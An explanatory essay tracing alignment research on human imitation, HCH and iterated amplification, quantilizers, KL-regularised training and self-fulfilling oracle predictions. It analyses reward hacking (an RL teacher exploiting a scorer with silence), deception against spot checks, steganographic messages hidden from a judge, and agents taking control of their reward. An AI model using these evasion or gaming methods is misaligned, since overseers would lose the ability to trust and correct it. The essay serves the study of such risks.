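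The expert therefore has to understand Eva as well as the task. If Eva has only a short list of weights, the expert can just read them. If Eva is a neural network, reading the weights isn't enough, so Christiano suggested that the expert could learn by trial and error, or that developers could train Eva to explain its guesses. AI could also help, because an expert who only tells a program to "move to point X" will leave a path through the game that looks less distinctively human.

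Christiano pointed out that researchers already did something like this without saying so, by choosing tasks and methods that their systems could copy. He thought spelling the process out would show how it might work with much stronger systems.

Playing the full game for every decision would take up all of Hugh's time, so once Arthur is trained, he usually just acts. Now and then, at random or when another program suspects an error, the system pauses before Arthur's action takes effect. Hugh studies the situation and chooses his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva then guesses which action came from whom. Arthur gains 1 point if she is wrong and loses 1 if she is right. He chooses every action as if people were going to check it.

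### What act-based agents have in common

By then Christiano had three designs that seemed to belong together, and he called them "act-based" at Yudkowsky's suggestion. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of. An imitator takes the action the user would tell it to take. A narrow value learner works out what the user wants in the short term and acts on that.

Suppose someone asks for a train ticket to Leeds. The approval-directed agent buys the ticket that the traveller would rate highest after some thought, and the imitator buys the one the traveller would have picked. The narrow value learner infers from past trips that the traveller likes window seats and dislikes changing trains, and chooses accordingly. None of the three considers whether the traveller would be better off staying at home, whereas a system that pursued the traveller's long-term good might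 do so, and might then decline to buy the ticket.

Christiano argued on Arbital that systems like these only need to be roughly right at first. A system needs very little understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of a machine killing them, would not kill themselves if they were in the machine's place, and do not want to die for the sake of some errand. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape with a large crater around the correct one. A system that starts with any interpretation in the crater will ask the user what to do and will not manipulate them, and the user's answers will bring it closer to the centre.

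Like the argument that approval-directed agents fail gracefully, this one depends on the user being able to notice and correct the mistakes. The commenter Ryan Carey added that the argument works better for a system that samples from the range of things people do than for one that searches for the best-scoring action. A small error in a model of human behaviour matters little if the system mostly does ordinary things.

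Christiano admitted that act-based systems have only as much foresight as their users. The users must be wise for the system to act wisely, and he thought they needed to be roughly its intellectual peers. He hoped this was less demanding than it sounds, since it might be enough if a person could evaluate in a few days what the machine decides in a few seconds. People could also leave the judging to someone they trust, as they already do with the engineers at Google, and get help from other AI systems.

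He meant the approach to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when he expected all current thinking about AI to be obsolete anyway.

### Imitating a person who has help

Many people working on AI safety had little interest in imitation, because a copy of a person seems unable to do better than the person. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk of the expert that its features can measure. Christiano agreed that the objection was intuitive but thought it "isn't quite right", since the person giving the demonstration can also use AI.

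*Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* describes a process in which a program first learns to imitate a person. The person then does harder tasks with several copies of the program as assistants, and a new program learns to imitate what the person does with this help. The new program becomes the next assistant, and the process repeats. In chess, the person might want assistants that evaluate positions or point out the main considerations. The person would then have to demonstrate those smaller tasks as well as the moves.

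The person may end up adding nothing. If an assistant learns to evaluate chess positions by a mechanical rule, for example, the process can turn into ordinary reinforcement learning with, as Christiano put it, "a gratuitous human in the loop". A convincing demonstration would need a task where the person contributes enough to justify the expense. Christiano expected to spend thousands of dollars or hundreds of hours gathering the data.

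He also suggested that programs should imitate explanations as well as actions. A single move in a game is harder to judge than the final result, so a learner that copies isolated moves may not pick up what made them good. If the expert explains each move, the learner has more to copy and a second program can criticise the explanation. Developers of language models later applied a similar idea by training models on worked solutions as well as final answers.

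In January 2016, Christiano described an idealised setup in which a person, Hugh, can ask a machine questions, and the machine answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he could also consult it. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself who can consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", after Yudkowsky suggested an acronym that contains itself.

Suppose someone asks HCH whether a town should move its library. Hugh spends an hour on the question and passes on ten sub-questions about the cost, the building, the bus routes and so on. The ten people who receive them each do the same, and this continues down to the third level below Hugh, where people answer without help. The total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 hours of thought, or about 28 weeks of full-time work. If everyone on a level works at the same time, the answer takes roughly four hours. Two more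 levels would bring the total to 111,111 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work.

No town would hire 1,111 people for this, but a program that imitates one person thinking for an hour could do the work of all of them. Christiano called HCH the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment". HCH has the same purpose as the simulated person with unlimited computing power in his 2012 proposal, but developers can build approximations of HCH.

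It isn't clear that 1,111 separate hours can achieve as much as 1,111 hours from one person. The person who counts bus stops never sees the rest of the problem, and some ideas may come only to someone who has worked on the whole question for weeks. Christiano said that HCH could be thought of as a human thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody knew whether it would go well. The non-profit Ought later set out to test whether people could split up hard questions this way.

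Errors can also spread up the tree. If each answer is right 99% of the time and a single mistake anywhere ruins the result, the chance that all 1,111 answers are right is about 1 in 70,000. For most real questions, a single mistake matters less, since a town can miscount its bus stops and still make a sensible decision. But a large tree still needs people who check the answers they receive.

Christiano distinguished the ideal tree from a version developers could run, in which a predictor estimates what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. This is easier than predicting the ideal tree's output, but generally less accurate. He suspected that the practical version would not make full use of the underlying predictor's abilities.

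ALBA, another 2016 proposal, turned this into a reinforcement learning procedure. A human trains the first agent by supplying its rewards. Many copies of that agent, working together with more time, form a more capable overseer, which supplies the rewards for the next agent. Each overseer should be more capable than the agent it trains, and each agent should inherit its overseer's good intentions.

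The critical post *ALBA* doubted that this last idea makes sense, although it considered the proposal good in practice. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people can imagine, but a more capable agent can bring about circumstances that nobody imagined, where the reward may no longer match. On this view, a system is aligned only relative to what it is able to do, so alignment is not a fixed property that can be passed on as the system's ability grows. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* objected on more technical grounds that analysing ALBA would require modelling people as agents with limited computing power, and that no existing model of that kind could show that HCH works.

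### The exchange with MIRI

Christiano also debated act-based agents with Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers in long comment threads. Yudkowsky preferred to start with a cautious version of Bostrom's genie that would try to cause few side effects and report any large ones it expected. Christiano thought this would be too slow to be practical, because people would have to take part in every significant decision.

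He therefore described a way to turn any genie into an act-based agent. When the genie would consult a person, the new system usually predicts what the person would say and carries on as if they had said it. It consults the person only occasionally, say one time in a thousand. Christiano claimed that if the person behaves sensibly, the new system fails catastrophically only if the genie would have failed too, or if it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, in which the system predicts on the assumption that it is in a simulation.

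Yudkowsky doubted that a machine could detect every error in its predictions that is obvious to a person. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into but a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The machine predicts "red" again, which is reasonable given its data but absurd to the person. The barrels stood for parts of human judgment that even thousands of examples may not reveal.

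He was also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person would raise an important objection in 1 out of 100 rounds of instructions. A machine that always predicts the most likely response will never raise it, and will still be right in 99% of rounds. But if the rounds are independent, there is a 63% chance that a real person would have objected at least once in 100 rounds. The machine has therefore removed a safeguard, even though each of its predictions was reasonable.

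That failure comes from always choosing the most likely response. An imitator that samples from its predictions would raise the objection about as often as the person does, if its probabilities are accurate. Sampling doesn't help with the tenth barrel, where the probabilities are wrong.

Yudkowsky thought it might be much easier to build a cautious genie than a machine that predicts people accurately at every critical moment. A genie asked for a burrito could make one without predicting what people would think of the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. Christiano doubted that designers could define "harm" or "caution" without relying on predictions of what people would object to. He accepted that a machine would make mistakes about people, but he thought these would resemble its other mistakes, such as doing something the user didn't quite want, and would not make it determined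 to pursue some alien goal.

Yudkowsky compared the task to building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy everything, and guessed that Christiano did not feel the same way. Christiano agreed that they differed about the danger, but thought their practical disagreements came mostly from different approaches to research.

Christiano's argument about killing the user has held up fairly well as a claim about prediction, since language models easily predict that people object to being killed. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky worried about cases where the right answer is far less obvious, and about what a system does with its predictions.

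Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, discussed a related argument that she attributed to Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time. A system that predicts what someone will say after a minute may only need to recognise patterns. To predict what they will say after two weeks of work on a mathematical problem, it probably has to break the problem into parts and decide what to think about next, doing about as much planning as the person. Taylor worried that such a system might be very good at planning but only mediocre at working out the person's goal. It could then predict well during training but occasionally produce an excellent plan for the wrong goal.

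Christiano mostly agreed that predicting intelligent agents takes something like planning, but he rejected the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from this about what safety researchers should work on. Another participant in the thread argued that developers would not have to understand planning to build the predictor, because a network could learn to plan from examples. Taylor accepted this and narrowed her claim. She said developers might need to understand planning to train predictors of people *safely*, because a fairly accurate predictor could be dangerous even if a very accurate one would not be. She was not fully convinced by this argument herself. Developers have since built planning systems without a theory of how those systems plan, so only her narrower claim still matters.

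### Prosaic AI alignment

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about which AI systems to study. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to involve new techniques with new dangers, and wanted to prepare for those. Christiano thought researchers should first try to make existing techniques safe, because they could study these in detail and because advanced AI, if it arrived soon, would probably use them.

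He developed this view in "Prosaic AI alignment", a November 2016 post. He used "prosaic" to describe advanced AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce the quick part of human thinking, and that developers could add simple mechanisms such as memory and attention and use some form of reinforcement learning to train the combination to think as well as a person. He argued that this was likely enough to deserve serious work, but didn't predict that it would happen.

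This is one of the closest matches between the older writing and current AI. Language models are large neural networks built around a mechanism called attention, and developers use reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Christiano identified the main components, but he did not say that most of the models' ability would come from predicting text.

The assumption also changed what counted as a solution. Christiano wanted a safe version of each technique that worked about as well as the unsafe version, because otherwise competition would push developers towards the unsafe one. To meet this standard, imitation had to go beyond human level.

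### Iterated amplification

By 2018, Christiano had combined these ideas under the name "iterated amplification". Amplification means getting better answers from an existing system by running it for longer or having many copies work together, as in HCH. Distillation means training a new system to do the same work faster. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares alternating between the two to taking two steps forward and one step back. Each new system is stronger than the one before it but weaker than the amplified system that trained it, so the amplified system can still check its work.

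The FAQ addresses the worry that imitation loses small details each time. The loss might not matter after one round, but after a hundred the result could differ from the original in many subtle ways. The FAQ answers that imitation mainly serves to get each new system started. Most of the safety is supposed to come from reinforcement learning, in which the team rewards the new system for acceptable behaviour and for explaining its reasoning in detail. So by 2018 imitation had a much smaller role than in the 2015 posts.

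Amplification also has to keep errors from building up. If a system answers correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote among five independent copies is correct about 94% of the time. But copies of the same system are not independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Christiano also worried that some strange input might make the whole team behave unpredictably. The FAQ describes preserving good behaviour through amplification as an open problem.

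Thorough checks take a lot of work, so the team checks answers at random and punishes deception severely. If it checks 1% of answers, and an undetected deception earns 1 point, the penalty has to exceed 99 points for deception to lose points on average. The FAQ compares this to tax audits. The comparison fits an agent that weighs the expected consequences of deceiving its overseer. Christiano had proposed act-based systems partly to avoid building agents like that. The comparison also assumes that the team will recognise deception when it checks. According to the FAQ, getting a system to explain its reasoning in terms people can understand was a major unsolved problem, and the one Christiano was working on most.

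The FAQ describes a hypothetical first system, a program trained on all of Wikipedia that can answer new questions about social interactions or the physical world, and calls it "something like a proto-AGI". The program closely resembles a language model, and the FAQ appeared in the same year as OpenAI's first GPT. But the program is only a starting point, and repeated amplification would supply the greater abilities.

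OpenAI tested iterated amplification that year on simple computational problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. To find the distance from A to B, a system can find the distance to B from each of A's neighbours, take the smallest and add one step. It can learn to solve large networks from the answers to these smaller questions, without anyone supplying the correct answers for the large ones. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people. The experiments showed that the training cycle can work when there is a known way to split a problem into parts, but they did not test whether people can split up an open-ended question or whether good intentions persist through the cycle.

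Developers now use only parts of the scheme. They usually train an assistant first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the order the FAQ describes. Some of the training text comes from other models, which is a form of distillation. Language models also help to judge other models' work, as in Google DeepMind's 2025 experiments on short-sighted training. But in Christiano's scheme, each overseer was supposed to be a team stronger than the system it trained, with a chain of checks leading back to a person. Having one model score another does not guarantee either condition.

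Researchers still debate whether imitation is safe. In 2025, Cohen and Hutter examined six arguments, published between 2008 and 2023, that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and rejected all of them. Their case depends on the training target being a human, but amplification changes the target. A system trained to imitate a thousand copies of its predecessor, each of which learned from an earlier team, is no longer imitating a person, so the evidence that people are fairly safe does not automatically apply to it.

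## MIRI's work on human imitators and quantilizers

Most of Christiano's schemes need a program that imitates a person reliably. In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at MIRI included building such a program among the eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and credited Christiano with much of the idea. Taylor had also been working on quantilizers, which do somewhat better than the people they copy without searching for the best possible action.

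### Robust human imitation

Taylor and colleagues turned to imitation because the alternatives looked worse. Writing down a complete objective by hand seemed impossibly hard. A system that learned people's goals from examples might settle on goals that look right but differ from the real ones in some untested case. They illustrated this with an old parable about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to measure brightness.

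A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank under cloud, and would ask someone. Taylor and colleagues extended this idea to a system whose whole objective is to do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. But a system scored on how well it predicts this person might operate on the person's brain to learn more. The problem was therefore to find a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves but does not reward this kind of interference.

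The agenda describes a simple version of the problem. In each round, a system receives a question in ordinary language and has to write the kind of answer that one particular human would write. It can learn from a large collection of questions that this human has already answered. The problem is how to train the system with a statistical guarantee that its answers will be good. The guarantee is meant to be strong, such as no significant mistakes after a certain period.

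Apart from the guarantee, this describes fairly accurately the first step developers later took to turn base models into assistants. The agenda did not suggest training the system on other people's writing first. That step matters a great deal because no single person could answer enough questions to teach a program English, chemistry and law from nothing.

Taylor and colleagues considered several existing methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward a demonstrator seems to be pursuing, and had already produced programs that flew helicopters as well as human pilots. They doubted that it would scale safely, because it treats people as if they were pursuing a reward, when people are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". They also considered training a second program to tell the system's answers from the human's, as in Christiano's imitation game. If the second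 program can judge grammar but not content, the system learns only to write grammatical sentences. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) developed the same approach for learning behaviour from expert demonstrations, and reported large gains over comparable methods.

The agenda calls variational autoencoders "particularly promising". These networks learn to compress each example into a short code and to rebuild the example from it. The main way to imitate human writing turned out to be generating one word after another, as image-captioning programs of the time typically already did, rather than using variational autoencoders. The agenda mentions image captioning only as evidence that neural networks can emulate human concepts.

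Taylor and colleagues were also unsure whether a system could do difficult work by imitating people, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering questions about topology. To imitate an engineer, it might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Language models made this less of a problem than it seemed, because they learn about engines and about the people who write about engines from the same text.

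### Judging an answer or predicting it

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* covers the same problem in nearly the same terms. It probably dates from 2015–2017, when Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others wrote much of the site's material, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The page compares two ways to train a program on questions and human answers.

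An adversarial judge can easily detect some failures. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, the judge can tell them apart by checking the grid. If there is an efficient way to imitate the person, the imitator can score well by using it.

The weakness is that the imitator may differ from people in ways the judge can't detect. In Arbital's example, people produce photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos with secret messages hidden in them. The MIRI agenda gives a version in which a more intelligent judge may not help. The lowest-order bits of each pixel in a picture look like random noise. If the imitator encrypts a message so that only some third party can read it, and stores it in those bits, the judge can't distinguish it from the usual noise.

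Alternatively, the imitator can assign a probability to every possible answer and be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. Arbital calls this "retrodiction", because it must be possible to show in hindsight that the real answer was likely. This method avoids the problem of hidden messages without anyone having to find them. If the imitator gives half its probability to photos with hidden messages, which people almost never produce, every ordinary photo gets half the probability it could have had. This adds one bit to the penalty each time the person produces an ordinary photo.

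This protection is much weaker against rare misbehaviour. If an imitator assigns only 1% of its probability to photos with messages, its loss rises by about 0.015 bits per photo, which could easily go unnoticed among its other errors.

One of the two drawbacks of retrodiction that Arbital lists is that it is hard to tell when the imitator is doing badly in absolute terms. An average penalty of 40 bits could mean that the imitator is poor or that the person is unpredictable. By contrast, a judge who can check a Sudoku can tell whether a solution is correct.

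The other is computational. A task may be easy to do even when the probabilities of its possible results are hard to calculate. Suppose someone picks two large prime numbers at random and writes down their product. A program can imitate this perfectly by doing the same thing. But to calculate the probability of a given number, the program has to determine whether that number is the product of two such primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The MIRI agenda describes a similar problem with variational autoencoders, which can efficiently imitate people only by using methods that can also work backwards from the finished answer to the steps that led to it.

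Language models use the log-probability score. Splitting each answer into tokens makes this practical, because the probability of the whole answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities. For example, if a person answered "Where do puffins nest?" with "In burrows." and this was split into three tokens, the answer's probability would be the product of those three tokens' probabilities.

| Token | Probability, given the question and the tokens before it | Penalty in bits |
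|---|---|---|
| In | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| burrows | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| . | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Whole answer | 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 3.32 |

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the penalty for an answer is the total of the penalties for its tokens. Training a program to give high probability to human answers is therefore the same as training it to predict each next token of those answers. If developers apply the score to whole documents instead of answers, they get a language model's pretraining objective. The Arbital page gives this score, but it does not mention splitting answers into tokens or using ordinary documents as data.

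Splitting answers into tokens lets a model always calculate an answer's probability, since it gives a probability for every possible token at each step. This doesn't make products of two large primes any easier to recognise. A language model will spread its probability over many other numbers and score worse than an imitator that could recognise the right ones.

The computational problem also arises in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If only the answer is the prediction target, its probability is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up.

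### Quantilizers

A faithful imitator does about as well as the person it copies. A maximiser, which takes the action with the highest expected utility, can do much better, but it may choose an action that scores well only because its designers overlooked a downside. Taylor designed quantilizers as a compromise between the two. LessWrong's *Quantilization* dates two of her posts about them to September 2015 and January 2016. Between those dates, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced a workshop paper on quantilizers.

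A quantilizer takes a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution. The base distribution gives each action a probability, for example the probability that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1 it samples from the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

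Suppose a hospital uses a quantilizer to plan operations, with past human plans as the base distribution. The utility function rewards short waiting times but leaves out emergencies. One human plan in 1,000 is disastrous because it leaves no surgeon free at night, and these plans may well score highly. A maximiser could choose such a plan every time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top-scoring tenth of plans. Even if every disastrous plan falls within that tenth, they make up 0.001 / 0.1 = 1% of it, so the risk of choosing one is at most 1%.

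The same reasoning works for any kind of harm. A quantilizer can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/q, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, however badly the designers chose the utility function. The designers can also see how much more risk they accept when they lower q to make the system more ambitious. In the hospital example, q = 0.01 allows a risk of up to one in 10, and q = 0.001 gives no protection.

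Taylor also proved that no system can achieve higher expected utility than a quantilizer under this kind of limit. Designers who don't know which harms they have overlooked would want the limit to hold for every possible harm. The system then can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution, because a harm caused only by that action would break the limit. Expected utility is therefore highest when the system makes the best actions 1/q times as likely and never takes the others, as a quantilizer does.

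Bostrom had suggested a simpler way to make a system less extreme, by letting it stop at a good-enough result. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that a good-enough plan can still be extreme. If a machine has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible. It might also build a maximiser to do the job. A quantilizer would seldom do this, as long as the people in its base distribution seldom do.

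The 2016 agenda describes the choice of base distribution as the main problem. A random action from the whole distribution must be safe, and a random action from the top 1% must be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict when the task is hard. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, q must be about one in a million, and the limit then allows a million times the usual harm.

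Another problem is that the limit applies to each choice separately. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes three choices in a row, a harmful combination can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Taylor imagined a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Each decision can become at most twice as likely as the coin would make it. But if another computer records a million trades as ones and zeros and runs the result as software, the trades could encode a hostile AI, which a million coin tosses would almost never do.

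Taylor also worried about ordinary actions with very large consequences. A driver who leaves home five minutes late may prevent one fatal accident and cause another. When people act, these effects roughly cancel out. A quantilizer may multiply the harm by 10 but not the benefit, if its utility function doesn't count the benefit.

### From quantilizers to language models

In 2015 nobody had a good base distribution over human behaviour in general. A base language model now provides a rough one for human writing, although its training text includes the work of fraudsters as well as careful people. Developers can approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 by sampling 1,000 answers from the model, scoring them and picking one at random from the best 100.

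A more common method is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best. An answer can only win if it is among the n, so its probability rises at most n-fold. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its winner comes from the top tenth of the distribution only 65% of the time, because all ten answers may fall below it. Both limits apply to a single answer. An agent that uses best-of-10 for each of a hundred steps has no useful limit on how much more likely a whole sequence of steps can become.

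Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. Developers usually measure how far it has drifted from the base model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each of many answers sampled from the trained model, they divide its probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model and take the logarithm. The KL is the average of these logarithms. Training then aims to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), this objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from checking whether answers are correct, though practical algorithms only approximate it.

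*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result as the base model's probability for each answer multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

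Suppose a base model gives an honest answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and flattery earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, flattery rises to 2.7%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. A rare answer can become the usual one if its reward is high enough compared with β, although an answer the base model would never give stays at zero.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action becomes, whereas a KL penalty limits only the average. This makes a large difference for rare disasters. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL of about 3.3 bits from its base distribution, and in the hospital example it chose a disastrous plan at most 1% of the time. Another system with the same KL could choose one about 43% of the time if it made only the disastrous plans more likely and otherwise behaved exactly like the base distribution.

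### When the base model is an imitator

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Stuart Russell (2025) found a further problem. A KL penalty keeps a trained model near the base model, but developers want it to stay near the people whom the base model imitates. Suppose these people would never do a certain thing, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A trained model that matches the imitator exactly will also do it one time in 1,000, so its KL from the people is infinite even though its KL from the imitator is zero.

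Training on log probability does little to remove such errors, for the same reason it lets a few hidden messages through. It penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for assigning some probability to something they never do.

Cohen and colleagues proved their main result for an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction. Like AIXI, it assigns weight to every possible program, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length.

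1. Take any program that predicts the human demonstrators well.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some particular event happens for the first time. From then on, it predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The variant is longer by some number of bits, D. These extra bits describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan.
4. Before the event, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the original. The variant keeps at least 1/2^D of the original's weight.
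5. When the event happens, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking plan, and its KL from the imitator will be at most about D bits over the rest of its life.

The switch adds D bits of KL only once. If D is 1,000 bits and the agent then writes a million tokens, that averages 0.001 bits per token, which would look negligible to a developer who monitors the KL of each token.

The argument holds no matter how well the demonstrators behaved. More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compared the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The argument also depends on their assumption that a sufficiently capable agent could get nearly the maximum reward only by taking control of its own reward, which they thought fairly plausible for an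 agent acting in the real world.

An agent that can work out what earns reward in a new situation can sometimes also work out what normal behaviour would be there, but rewards often carry over more easily than habits do. It is easy to recognise that someone has cured malaria, and much harder to say which steps towards a cure a normal person would have taken.

A quantilizer that chose a single plan for all its future actions would be much less vulnerable. If the imitator had a one in a million chance of choosing the reward-seeking plan, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would have at most a one in 100,000 chance of choosing it. That protection disappears if the quantilizer chooses again at every step, as in the share-trading example.

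Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The base model wrote the student's lines, and reinforcement learning trained an agent to write the teacher's. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive another program judged it to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, so they gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, of either 10 or 20 nats. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

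The agent learned to make the teacher say nothing. The student then often said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish the silence, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it could only partly establish the silence. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat one in about 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat one in about 89%.

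Lengthening the conversation while keeping the same total KL budget lowered the KL per token but did not reduce the share of empty replies. That share stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and increased with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues concluded that developers should watch the total KL instead of the average per token.

Ten nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even that share of conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept responding with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They concluded that the base model makes simple behaviour far more likely than it is among people. They were guessing about the training data, which they did not examine. Web text contains many broken transcripts and blank lines, so silence may be more common in it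 than they assumed.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can use a small KL budget to push a base model into simple and inhuman behaviour. It doesn't show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event or taking control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues thought current systems were too weak for that. Their theory also requires that the best strategies for earning reward are generally simple, and they had no evidence of this. The agent could earn reward by the simple strategy of staying silent only because the scoring program happened to give half a point for an empty reply.

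They propose a more cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda had described in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose it has two plausible models of a pharmacist. One gives a 70% chance of filling a prescription and a 30% chance of phoning the doctor, and the other gives 50% to each. The imitator fills the prescription 50% of the time, phones the doctor 30% of the time, and asks a person what to do the remaining 20% of the time.

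If the set includes an accurate model of the pharmacist, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the pharmacist would. A trained model that stays near the imitator then stays at least as near to the pharmacist, and any system with a finite KL divergence from the imitator won't do anything the pharmacist would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had also proved that the imitator asks for help less often as it learns.

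MIRI's 2016 agenda had discussed a similar method, KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, for cases like the tanks. A KWIK learner answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient versions existed only for very simple sets of hypotheses. The cautious imitator has much the same problem, since nobody has found a practical way to approximate it for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues suggested that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible ones, but they were reluctant to rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the models might all leave out the same possibility.

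## Counterfactual oracles and predictions that change what they predict

A system that forecasts next week's events can change them, because people may read the forecast and act on it, whereas an imitator that learns from an archive can't change what the archive contains. If the forecaster's designers reward accuracy, it can do well by working out what will happen or by predicting something that its readers then bring about. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle only when nobody reads its answer, so that it gains no reward from influencing readers.

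### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a machine's estimate of the chance that a bank will suffer a run this week. The chance is 10% if nothing is published, but readers who see a high figure withdraw their money, so publishing a chance x makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8x. The only estimate that is still accurate once published is 50%, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. This self-fulfilling prediction, which mathematicians call a fixed point, makes a run five times as likely as it would be if nothing were published.

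A machine designed only to get a good score won't announce 50%. The Brier score, for example, penalises the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a run and 0 for no run. Announcing 50% gives a penalty of 0.25. Announcing 0% gives an average penalty of 0.1, because a run still happens one time in ten. Announcing 100% also gives 0.1, because the panic makes a run happen nine times in ten. The score therefore gives the machine no reason to prefer calm to panic. If the initial chance were 12%, announcing 100% would be the better choice, with a penalty of 0.08 against 0.12 for announcing 0%. The logarithmic penalty discourages announcing 0% or 100% but still favours extremes, and the best announcements under it are about 4% and 96%.

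In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring announcement is almost never a fixed point, meaning a prediction that is still accurate once it has been announced. With two possible outcomes, designers can construct a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring announcement as close to a fixed point as they like, but the rule must punish the same error enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee this closeness.

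A machine can also cause the run without planning anything. Suppose its designers retrain it every week to match what happened after its last announcements. It starts by announcing 10%, which makes the true chance 18%. It then announces 18%, which makes the true chance 24.4%, and its announcements gradually approach 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues think that procedures of this kind could be safer than maximising the score, because they lead to honest predictions and don't select among fixed points for any purpose. But an honest prediction of 50% may ruin a bank that would probably have survived if the machine had announced nothing. There may also be more than one honest prediction. In their bank example, readers respond less evenly, and 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points.

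LessWrong commenters noticed the problem in April 2011 while discussing the post *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* The post proposed a predictor that approximates Solomonoff induction, the ideal method behind Cohen and colleagues' proof. One commenter agreed that a box that only predicts the next bit would have no reason to manipulate anyone. Another replied that once predictions affect the data, accurate prediction turns into a search for fixed points. For example, an oracle asked who would be likely to kill tomorrow in a world without oracles would probably list fewer people than one asked who will kill after the police receive its answer and break down people's doors. The first commenter accepted this.

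### Making a machine indifferent

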